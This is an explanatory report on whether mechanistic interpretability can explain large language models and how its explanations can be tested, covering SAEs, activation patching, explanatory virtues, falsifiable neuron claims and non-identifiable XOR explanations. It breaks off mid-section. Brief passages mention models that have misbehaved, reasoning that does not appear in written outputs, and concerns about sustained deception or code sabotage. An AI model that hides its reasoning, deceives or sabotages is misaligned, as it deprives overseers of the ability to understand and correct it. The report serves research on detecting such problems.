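# Can mechanistic interpretability explain large models, and how can its explanations be tested?

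## What mechanistic interpretability does, and the two doubts about it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Most of the work today concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other researchers study these models from outside, by scoring their answers on test questions or by measuring which words of a prompt mattered most to an answer. Mechanistic researchers look for the steps between the prompt and the answer, and for evidence that those steps cause the answer. They use the word "mechanism" roughly as biologists do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon, and argues that knowing the mechanism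 helps a researcher see how to change that phenomenon.

Researchers have to look for these mechanisms because nobody designed them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Developers choose a network's layout, training data and training procedure. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next.

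Early work suggested that people might be able to understand what neural networks learn. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what the units in an image network responded to, and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. Others examined text networks by hand and found units that tracked quotation marks or the length of a line. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting candidate concepts from language models with billions of weights.

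As mechanistic interpretability has grown, it has faced two doubts. Its methods may stop working as models get larger, and its explanations may be stories that no one could prove wrong. Judging either doubt requires some knowledge of a model's parts and what researchers do with them.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer reads from that list and adds to it, and this running list is called the residual stream. An activation is the number a unit of the network outputs on a given input, or the list of such numbers at one layer. Unlike the network's weights, activations change from prompt to prompt.

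A layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (or feed-forward block). Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on every token so far, then adds a mixture of information from them, in those proportions, to the stream. In "The capital of France is", a head might carry something about France to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), then multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. A neuron is one entry in that longer list.

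Leaving out a rescaling step, the whole layer comes to this:

stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream equals the starting list plus everything the heads and MLPs have written. The model turns that final list into a probability for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask how much any single component contributed.

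The weights are open to inspection and the arithmetic is simple, but nobody can read the weights as a program. One obstacle is that the individual numbers in the residual stream have no meaning by themselves. An engineer could rotate the whole space of the stream, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that computes exactly the same thing with different numbers. Neurons can't be rotated this way without changing the computation, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

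A network may also learn a method that no person would have thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five makes two. The network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and wrap round. Researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect.

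### Splitting, describing and testing

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. Researchers split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. When a test fails, they revise the description or the split.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network neuron by neuron. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that is supposed to stand for one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across many numbers. Williams and colleagues complain that people also use "feature" for the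 thing in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In this report, it always means the thing inside the network.

The usual explanation for why a network would mix cats with cars is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. A thousand-dimensional space can fit at most a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and Cammarata rejects it as the explanation of the classic examples. Even so, it is the main reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are popular. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large set. Researchers hope that each of those units is a feature.

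Once researchers have identified a model's parts, they describe them. The simplest way is to collect the inputs on which a part is most active and look for what they have in common. If the twenty text snippets that most activate a unit all mention bridges, researchers label it the bridge unit. Another way is to see which next words become more likely when the part is active. Sharkey and colleagues insist that either kind of description is only a hypothesis. The top snippets, in particular, show what correlates with a part's activity but may not show what causes it.

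Researchers usually test an explanation by interfering with the network. In ablation, they switch off part of the network, or replace its output with an average, to see what changes. In activation patching, they copy an internal activation from the run on one input into the run on another. For example, they might copy an activation from "the capital of Italy is" into the run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that activation carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment can't detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

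Researchers use such experiments to identify circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is supposed to carry out one behaviour. Researchers want an explanation to be faithful as well as to reproduce the behaviour, because two different procedures can give the same answers. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes to produce its output.

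### The doubt about scale

Much of the best-understood work concerns small models and well-defined tasks. The clock-arithmetic transformer, for example, performed only that one task. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an attempt to test mechanistic claims against fixed numerical standards, studies models ranging from a two-layer transformer to Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights. The largest models now have trillions of weights, more than ten thousand times as many.

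Besides size, the choice of tasks is a problem. Researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are easy to define and study, which makes the job look easier than it would be for a task chosen at random. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who searches for his keys under the lamp because that is where the light is. Attempts on less convenient tasks have gone less well. Most current methods for finding circuits also explain why a model produced one particular token, as Barez and colleagues point out, while the behaviours that worry people, such as sustained deception, unfold over many tokens.

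Testing every component also takes much more compute in a large model, because each exact patching experiment normally needs a fresh run of the model and there are a great many components to test. Faster approximations estimate the effect of a patch without carrying it out, but the estimate can be poor.

Some critics think that better tools would not help. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, much of a model's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. An explanation short enough for a person to follow will tend to leave out those cases, which are often the dangerous ones. These omissions are acceptable when the goal is to learn what a neuron mostly responds to, but not when it is to guarantee that a model will never sabotage code.

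Two leading industry teams have since changed course. Smith et al. (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure its progress directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and now gives more of its effort to work that should improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

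Lindsey attributes these moves largely to need, because models have misbehaved in ways that call for investigation and more of their problem-solving now happens without appearing in their written reasoning. The moves therefore need not be an admission that the methods fail on large models. Some researchers are also optimistic about scale. Cammarata thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of weights. Barez and colleagues list scale among the field's limitations but regard it as an open challenge, not a fundamental barrier.

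### The doubt about stories

A just-so explanation is a story that is fitted to observations after they are made and that no planned test could refute. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's 1902 children's book *Just So Stories*, which includes a story about how the leopard got his spots. In 1978, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used the phrase to criticise evolutionary accounts of behaviour. Gould and Lewontin (1979) gave the fullest statement of this criticism in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*.

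Gould and Lewontin criticised a habit they called the adaptationist programme. Biologists would divide an organism into traits and then explain each trait as something that natural selection had shaped for a purpose. Gould and Lewontin allowed that many of these explanations might be true. They objected that biologists often required only that an explanation be consistent with natural selection, even though "plausible stories can always be told", and that when one story failed, biologists replaced it with another of the same kind.

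One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was away, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and were also aggressive towards their own mates. The later times, they reacted much less. Barash reasoned that a rival threatens a male's paternity only until the eggs are laid. But the males might have recognised the dummy, and Gould and Lewontin suggested settling the question by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other biologists repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, they found no such aggression towards females. They kept the evolutionary explanation anyway by supposing that replacement mates were scarcer in that species.

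Barash has since called "just-so story" a derogatory term for a hypothesis, and he has a point, because every hypothesis begins as a story. A hypothesis is more than a just-so story if it is falsifiable, meaning that its proponents say in advance what result would show it wrong.

Interpretability closely parallels this, because researchers divide a network into parts and say what each part is for. The division itself can be wrong, as in one of Gould and Lewontin's examples, the human chin. Biologists who treated the chin as a separate trait, rather than as the place where two fields of growth meet, got its evolution wrong. The descriptions can also be wrong. The inputs that score highest on an arbitrary direction in a network's activations often share a plausible theme, as Sharkey and colleagues report, so a good theme is weak evidence that the network uses that direction. Such evidence needs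 a null model, a comparison case with nothing to find, such as a network with random weights, to show what results the same method produces there.

Sharkey and colleagues say researchers in the field too often treat hypotheses as conclusions. They add that published papers usually present only the final description of a circuit, so readers seldom learn how many earlier ones failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* argues that from a single claim such as "this head is an induction head" (a head that helps the model continue a sequence it has already seen), a sceptic cannot tell whether a researcher has found the mechanism or fitted a story to noise. It proposes setting a numerical threshold before the analysis, so that a claim that misses the threshold has failed and nobody can quietly restate it in a weaker form. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds mechanistic work more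 testable than heatmaps and similar pictures of what a model attends to, but says many current interpretations still fall short of a proper standard of falsifiability.

Still, interpretability researchers can rerun a network on the same input as often as they like, with any single activation changed, whereas evolutionary biologists cannot rerun evolution. If explanations of networks are just-so stories, it is mostly because nobody has run the right test.

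### Why the doubts are worse together

Running the right test is harder on a large model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often used in experiments, has 144 attention heads. Any subset of them could be the circuit for some behaviour, which gives about 2 × 10^43 candidates, without counting neurons or connections. Doubling the number of heads squares that figure. Most candidates would fail immediately, but the more there are, the more likely it is that several will pass the same test. If several do, the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated criteria do not single it out from the alternatives.

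People can check a shrinking share of features by hand, because SAEs now yield millions from a single model. A researcher who spent ten minutes on each feature would need more than eighty working years for one million, and Barez and colleagues call manual inspection impractical at current sizes. So researchers have language models write the descriptions, and often score them as well. But a language model can write a fluent summary of almost any twenty snippets, even unrelated ones. Suppose half of a million such descriptions are false and the test wrongly passes one false description in a hundred. Five thousand false descriptions would then pass, and no person would have read most of them.

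## What makes an explanation good, and whether a large model must have one

A test can rule out a false explanation only if the explanation is specific enough to fail it. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that much interpretability research did not offer explanations that specific. Researchers would present something intuitively appealing, such as a map of the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier or a description of what activated a single neuron, and readers would feel that they understood the network. Leavitt and Morcos thought this habit risked an illusion of progress and had sometimes already produced one.

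Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels important to a network's output, show how an explanation can look right but be wrong. In a photograph that the network labels "dog", the map often highlights the dog. AI Frontiers recounts an experiment in which researchers set layers of a network to random values, destroying what those layers had learned. The maps barely changed, so they could not have been showing what the network had learned.

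Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to use intuition as a source of hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and they graded hypotheses from very weak to strong. A saliency map alone rules nothing out, but a researcher can use it to make a refutable prediction, such as that erasing the highlighted pixels will change the classifier's answer more often than erasing the same number of random pixels.

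### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable, as well as what they call model-level, ontic and causal-mechanistic.

A model-level explanation covers the network, not the software around it. A chatbot consists of a network, a rule for picking a token from the network's probabilities, and often a search tool or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that focusing on the network limits what mechanistic work can explain, because people interact with whole systems. Several models working together may do things that no explanation of any one of them would predict.

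An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen" is not ontic, even though each step leads to the next, because there is no aether. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives every step from cause to effect. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but leaves out the steps. A correlation is not a causal-mechanistic explanation either. Shark attacks rise with ice-cream sales, but only because hot weather increases both. A statement of purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood", doesn't explain how the heart pumps. Many descriptions of network parts have the same gap. For example, "this attention head copies the name to the end of the sentence" describes what the head does but not how it does it.

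Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish explanatory faithfulness, which concerns the network's steps, from behavioural faithfulness, which concerns only its outputs. An explanatorily faithful account predicts values close to the network's activations at each layer.

Suppose a network adds three numbers and answers 13 for 3 + 4 + 6. One explanation is that it adds the first two numbers and then the third. Another is that it adds the last two numbers first. Both explanations predict the right answer to every sum, so a researcher can't tell which is correct from the network's outputs. But the intermediate sum should be 7 if the network starts with 3 + 4, and 10 if it starts with 4 + 6. The researcher can check this with activation patching. She finds the activations that should hold the sum of the first two numbers, takes their values from a run on 1 + 1 + 6, and copies them into the run on 3 + 4 +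 6. If the network adds the first two numbers first and stores the result in those activations, its answer should change from 13 to 8.

This standard assumes that there is a fact about which steps the network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of those steps the "ur-explanation". They defend its existence by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the world. They also argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts a network's activations at layer after layer, including after interventions, it would be a miracle if the network were doing something quite different.

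The harder the predictions, the more of a miracle their success would be if the explanation were wrong. It is not surprising when an explanation fits a few activations on inputs much like the ones that suggested it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak. Their conclusion that the ur-explanation is unique is harder to accept. Successful predictions are a reason to think that an explanation is roughly right, but a different explanation might have predicted the same things. Researchers have already published incompatible accounts of the same small network.

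Williams and colleagues think that a network has no single correct explanation and no privileged set of parts, just as biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, since they accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision its user needs. On either view, the patching test on the adding network works the same way. Once a researcher has chosen the level of detail, the test shows whether the network's activations behave as the explanation predicts.

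### Choosing between explanations

Some useless explanations still meet the four conditions. One is a record of every multiplication and addition that the network carries out on a given input. It refers only to real parts of the model, leaves no gaps and makes testable predictions. For a model with a trillion weights, all of them in use, the record would list about two trillion operations for a single token. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and agree that it is not a good one.

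*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) assesses explanations by what philosophers of science call explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal. One virtue is accuracy, the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed data. Another is precision, which is how narrowly the explanation limits what could be observed. "Dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall" because it rules out every other rate.

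Two further virtues, co-explanation and unification, reward an explanation for tying observations together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define co-explanation as follows:

co-explanation = log [ P(all observations together, given the explanation) ÷ product of P(each observation, given the explanation) ]

Suppose a neuron is active on all ten French texts that a researcher tries. Under one explanation, each text is a separate fair coin toss, so this result has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Under another, a common cause makes the neuron active on either all ten texts or none, with even odds, so the result has a probability of 1 in 2. Under both explanations, the probability that the neuron is active on any single text is one half. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1 for the coin tosses and 512 for the common cause, or 0 and 9 in base-2 logarithms. Unification is the same quantity averaged over all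 possible data.

An explanation can score highly on all of this and still be bad. Conspiracy theories account for odd facts that the official story leaves out, and they connect events that seem unrelated. They fail mainly on simplicity, because each piece of evidence against them requires another plotter or cover-up. But researchers have no single agreed measure of simplicity. They can count the things an explanation refers to, measure how many bits it takes to state, or find the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, so researchers have some room to choose the one that suits them.

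The physicist David Deutsch added that a good explanation is hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because Demeter is sad while her daughter Persephone is away in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter arrives everywhere at once, and it is false, since Australia has summer during the northern winter. But a storyteller could swap in other gods and motives without changing any prediction. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is harder to vary because changing the tilt would change the seasons it predicts. The same tilt also explains why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.

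Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. They score an explanation by the logarithm of its accuracy, minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. The myth is easy to vary, because deleting Demeter and keeping "it gets cold once a year" gives a shorter explanation that predicts just as much. The formula also penalises ad hoc exceptions. Suppose a researcher adds "except in recipes" to a failing claim about a neuron. If the exception makes the data four times as probable but takes 10 bits to state, it gains 2 bits and loses 10, so the patched claim scores worse than the original.

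The remaining virtues include consistency, an appeal to general laws, and fruitfulness, which means successfully predicting things that nobody knew when the explanation was devised. For example, general relativity predicted how much the sun would bend starlight before Arthur Eddington measured the bending during the eclipse of 1919. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary as the most important virtues, and the complete record of a network's arithmetic lacks all three.

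Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find gaps in the field's main methods. Researchers mostly explain circuits one at a time and say little about how circuits relate to each other or which ones to expect in a new network. SAE explanations may be easy to vary, because a researcher could change some of an SAE's units with hardly any effect on the model's output. They worry that cataloguing features could become like naming beetles without learning how they evolved.

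Preferring simple explanations assumes that simplicity is a sign of truth inside a neural network. That assumption has served physics well, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may sometimes rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb. The true explanation would then be messy, and a preference for simple ones would lead researchers away from it. Judging an explanation by its new predictions is safer, because researchers can check them against the network.

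### The doctor and the male

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, by Isabelle Lee and colleagues, has a shorter list: claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Lee and colleagues want to use such claims to evaluate models, so they tie each standard to a task. Repairing a known fault requires a claim that an experiment could refute. Catching bad reasoning behind a good answer requires one that holds up on new kinds of input, and finding faults before users do requires one that predicts them.

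Their main example is a model that translates English into Spanish. Given "The doctor lost a stethoscope", it produces "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English does not give the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a choice, and the model used the masculine "el". It may have used the masculine because that is the default in Spanish, or it may associate doctors with men.

To keep things simple, Lee and colleagues imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model produce "el" whenever it is active. They could say that the neuron tracks doctors, which would mean that the model picks a gender on the basis of a job. Or they could say that it tracks males, which would be harmless. On data like the training data both readings fit perfectly, and collecting more such data would not help. The researchers need sentences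 in which the two come apart:

| Test sentence | If the neuron tracks doctors | If the neuron tracks males |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor said he was tired | active | active |
| The doctor said she was tired | active | inactive |
| The teacher said he was tired | inactive | active |
| The teacher said she was tired | inactive | inactive |

The training data contain no examples like the two middle rows. If the neuron tracks doctors, it should be active for the female doctor, and the model should wrongly call her "el doctor". If it tracks males, it should be active for the male teacher instead. If it is active for both or for neither, both readings are wrong.

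Lee and colleagues point out that the two readings may both be reproducible in the ordinary sense of giving the same result every time on familiar data. Only their different predictions about unfamiliar cases show which one a developer should act on. Lee and colleagues also imagine that nobody has ever thought of gender bias in translation. Researchers looking inside the model might notice that the directions for professions and for gender overlap. They could then predict that the model will mistranslate sentences about female doctors, and write a test for this, without having seen any female doctors in the data.

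Even if the neuron does track males, the model could still be biased. The neuron may be active for the doctor with the stethoscope because an earlier part of the network turned "doctor" into "male". A complete explanation would have to include that earlier bias.

Lee and colleagues rate four types of methods against their three standards: SAEs, attention maps, probes (small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations) and concept bottleneck models, which developers train to reach answers through concepts labelled by experts. None meets all three. Attention maps meet none, and SAEs fail on reproducibility and get a "maybe" on the other two.

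### "This neuron detects French"

Whether an explanation counts as good depends greatly on the criteria used to judge it. Suppose a researcher sees that the texts that most activate a neuron are all in French, and writes "this neuron detects French".

In its weak form, the claim is that the neuron responds to French text. Almost nothing could refute this, because it would still be true if the neuron responded just as much to Spanish, accented letters, or any mention of Paris.

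A strong version has to commit itself on all of these points, with numbers that the researcher fixes before the test:

- On text from sources that the researcher has not yet looked at, the neuron is active on at least 95% of French tokens. It is active on at most one token in 2,000 of Spanish, of Italian, or of English text about France.
- Setting the neuron to zero raises the model's loss on French text by at least 5%, and on other text by less than 0.5%.
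- Forcing the neuron to be active partway through an English text makes a French next word at least ten times as likely.

The two versions treat the same results very differently:

| What the researcher observes | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron is inactive on all French text | forbidden | forbidden |
| It is inactive on most French text without accents | allowed | forbidden |
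| It is active on one Spanish token in fifty | allowed | forbidden |
| It is active throughout English articles about Paris | allowed | forbidden |
| Setting it to zero changes nothing | allowed | forbidden |
| Forcing it on in English text changes nothing | allowed | forbidden |

The limit of one token in 2,000 is strict because French is rare in most collections of text. If French makes up 1% of the text, then 100 of every 10,000 tokens are French, and the neuron is active on 95 of them. If it were also active on 1% of the other 9,900 tokens, that would add 99 more, and more than half of its activity would be on text that isn't French. At one in 2,000, it adds about five, so 95% of the activity is on French.

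The three parts of the strong version correspond to three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activity represents something only if it carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and the pattern can misrepresent the thing. Forcing the neuron on in English text tests the third condition, because it should make the model treat English as French.

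The strong version is much more likely to be false. It may be false of every neuron in the model, which would be useful evidence that the model does not track French with single neurons. Even if the strong version passes every test, it is not yet a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, because it describes what the neuron responds to and affects but not how the earlier layers recognise French.

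### Must a human-sized explanation exist?

These criteria help researchers choose between explanations they already have. They do not guarantee that a large model has an explanation short and intelligible enough for a person to use, even though a complete record of its arithmetic always exists.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They imagine that a model uses some concepts that people share, some that people could learn with effort, and perhaps some "alien concepts" that no human could ever understand. The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the model's behaviour, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability needs at least the weak form to succeed, and suggest that a convincing case against it should make researchers reconsider their plans.

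Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and give no arguments for it. It covers only intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class", and nobody has yet defined such a class, so the principle is not yet falsifiable by the standards of this section. They ask other researchers to make it precise.

They model this principle on the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out any other's computations, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people with enough time, notes and tools can likewise understand any explanation. But understanding one could take more time than anyone has, so even if the principle is true, a large model may have no explanation that a person could finish reading.

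In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott say they think a short explanation is unlikely. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, engineers would have solved that problem long ago. People cannot fully explain their own choices either. For example, a driver who picks one of two identical parking spaces will often struggle to give a reason.

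Even an explanation as long as a book would be far smaller than a large model. A book of 100,000 words takes up about 600 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes, or about 1.7 million times as much. Reading that many books at one a week would take about 32,000 years.

These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because not every byte matters. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. But even if 99.9% of the weights were redundant, the rest would fill about 1,700 books.

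A better objection is that an explanation does not have to contain enough information to rebuild the model. One page can explain how a telephone directory works without listing any numbers. Similarly, a short account of how a model looks up capital cities might hold for every country. It would not show which capitals the model gets wrong, though, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about lost exceptions still applies. Explanations can also be short because they build on what the reader already knows. "It adds using Fourier transforms" is informative to a mathematician but means nothing to most other people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this by measuring an explanation's length relative to a background theory.

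### One behaviour, or a higher level

Few people need an explanation of a whole model at once. Someone asking why it answered "Paris" does not need to know how it writes sonnets. If a behaviour depended on only one weight in a million, the relevant part of a trillion-weight model would take up a megabyte, less than the text of two books, even before anyone simplified it by finding patterns. Researchers have to measure whether real behaviours are this compact. Explaining behaviours one by one also gives no assurance about those nobody has examined, which matters a great deal for safety.

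Another way to shorten an explanation is to describe the model at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracking every molecule in the air and psychologists study the mind without adding up neurons. They consider mechanistic interpretability reductionist and would give it fewer resources.

Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanism need not be small. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as one step in a larger mechanism, or explain the firing itself by a smaller one, the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither is more real or more mechanistic. If that is right, then much of what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend could count as mechanistic interpretability, provided that it finds causes, and the two sides mainly disagree about where to start. But a high-level account of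 a model will miss some exceptions, just as weather forecasts, which work without tracking molecules, are sometimes wrong. Researchers also can't count on building the high-level account out of low-level findings, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that these may be difficult or even impossible to translate upwards.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to a view he often meets, that as systems grow more complex, faithful explanations of them do too, until they are useless. He replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. Since biologists have not given up, he argues that "AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists."

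Potts is right that researchers have much better access to a network than biologists have to a cell. But perfect access has not brought understanding, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, and people built these networks only in the sense that they set up the training. The comparison with biology also gives reason to expect only a partial explanation, since biologists have learned an enormous amount about cells but nobody has an account of a whole cell that fits in a book. Potts grants that current approaches may not deliver the insights people need, but he treats the sceptics' view as a reason to look for better approaches and is optimistic that researchers will find them.

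Researchers could make progress on this question by measuring how much accuracy they lose as they shorten an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to do this with compact proofs, which Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove that at least a certain share of its answers are right. Without an explanation, she can still prove this by running the network on every possible input. That takes 10,000 runs for adding two numbers on a clock with a hundred hours, but about 10^94 for prompts of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A good explanation shortens the proof by showing that many inputs must give similar results, while keeping the proven accuracy close to the network's real accuracy. As of 2025, according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody knew how to get informative results of this kind for much larger models.

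## Why several explanations can fit the same network

An explanation is identifiable only if the evidence rules out competing explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrowed this term from statistics and checked whether the field's usual tests make explanations identifiable. In very small networks, hundreds or thousands of explanations often passed the same tests.

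Several explanations of the same network don't conflict if they describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible only when they cover the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but differ on which algorithm the network runs or where in the network it runs.

### Two recipes for XOR

The logical function XOR shows how such a disagreement can arise. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it in steps:

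- The exclusion recipe checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether it is true that they are not both 1. It answers 1 if both checks succeed.
- The cases recipe checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second input is 1. It answers 1 if either check succeeds.

Suppose a network has two hidden units with the values below and outputs 1 whenever those values add up to more than 2.

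| Inputs | Unit U | Unit V | U + V | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A researcher who favours the exclusion recipe can say that U records whether at least one input is 1, because U is 0 only when neither is, and that V records that the inputs are not both 1, because V is 0 only when they are. A colleague who favours the cases recipe can point out that U reaches 2 only when the first input alone is 1, and V reaches 2 only when the second input alone is 1.

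Both accounts fit every activation and every answer. More data would not help, because the table already covers every possible input. The two researchers disagree only about where to set the threshold between "off" and "on" for each unit. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a network they trained on XOR. One of its neurons worked as a "not both" gate with the threshold at −0.003 and as a "neither" gate with the threshold at 0.321.

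### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An experiment called an interchange intervention can distinguish the two recipes. It adds a step to activation patching. After copying a value from the network's run on one input (the source) into its run on another (the base), the researcher makes the matching swap in the proposed algorithm and checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same answer.

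If the base is 0, 0 and the source is 0, 1, swapping U changes it from 0 to 1 while V stays at 1. The sum is then 2, so the network answers 0. The cases recipe predicts this correctly, but the exclusion recipe wrongly predicts 1 because both of its checks now succeed. With 1, 1 as the base and 1, 0 as the source, the sum is again 2 and the network again answers 0, but this time the cases recipe wrongly predicts 1.

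Researchers summarise such results as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = number of base–source pairs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap ÷ number of all pairs

Four inputs make 16 base-source pairs, including those that pair an input with itself. The exclusion recipe matches the network on 12 of them (an IIA of 75%) and the cases recipe on 14 (87.5%). Neither is quite right, because this network adds two numbers that can each be 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who had tried only the cases recipe might have been satisfied with 87.5%.

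The theory behind this test is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. It starts with a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and from changes in one to changes in the other. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this always holds:

translation of (the network's state after a change) = the algorithm's state after the translated change

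*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not by itself show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Researchers therefore often require each variable to have its own set of neurons, with no neuron in two sets.

That requirement is often too strict for trained networks, which tend to spread information over shared neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned to compare two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm would check each pair and then compare the results. Researchers could not find these steps in any sets of neurons, but they found them after rotating the activation space. They used distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts the rotation until swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

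### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example, trained to compute XOR, had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They then tried both of the usual ways of looking for explanations.

One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers tried this on a network that computes XOR. They listed every possible circuit and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error when the rest of the network was removed. They then worked through each circuit layer by layer, looking for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of about 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

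The other way is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers tried the exclusion and cases algorithms, searching for groups of neurons that matched the steps of either one with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They found matches for both, 159 in total.

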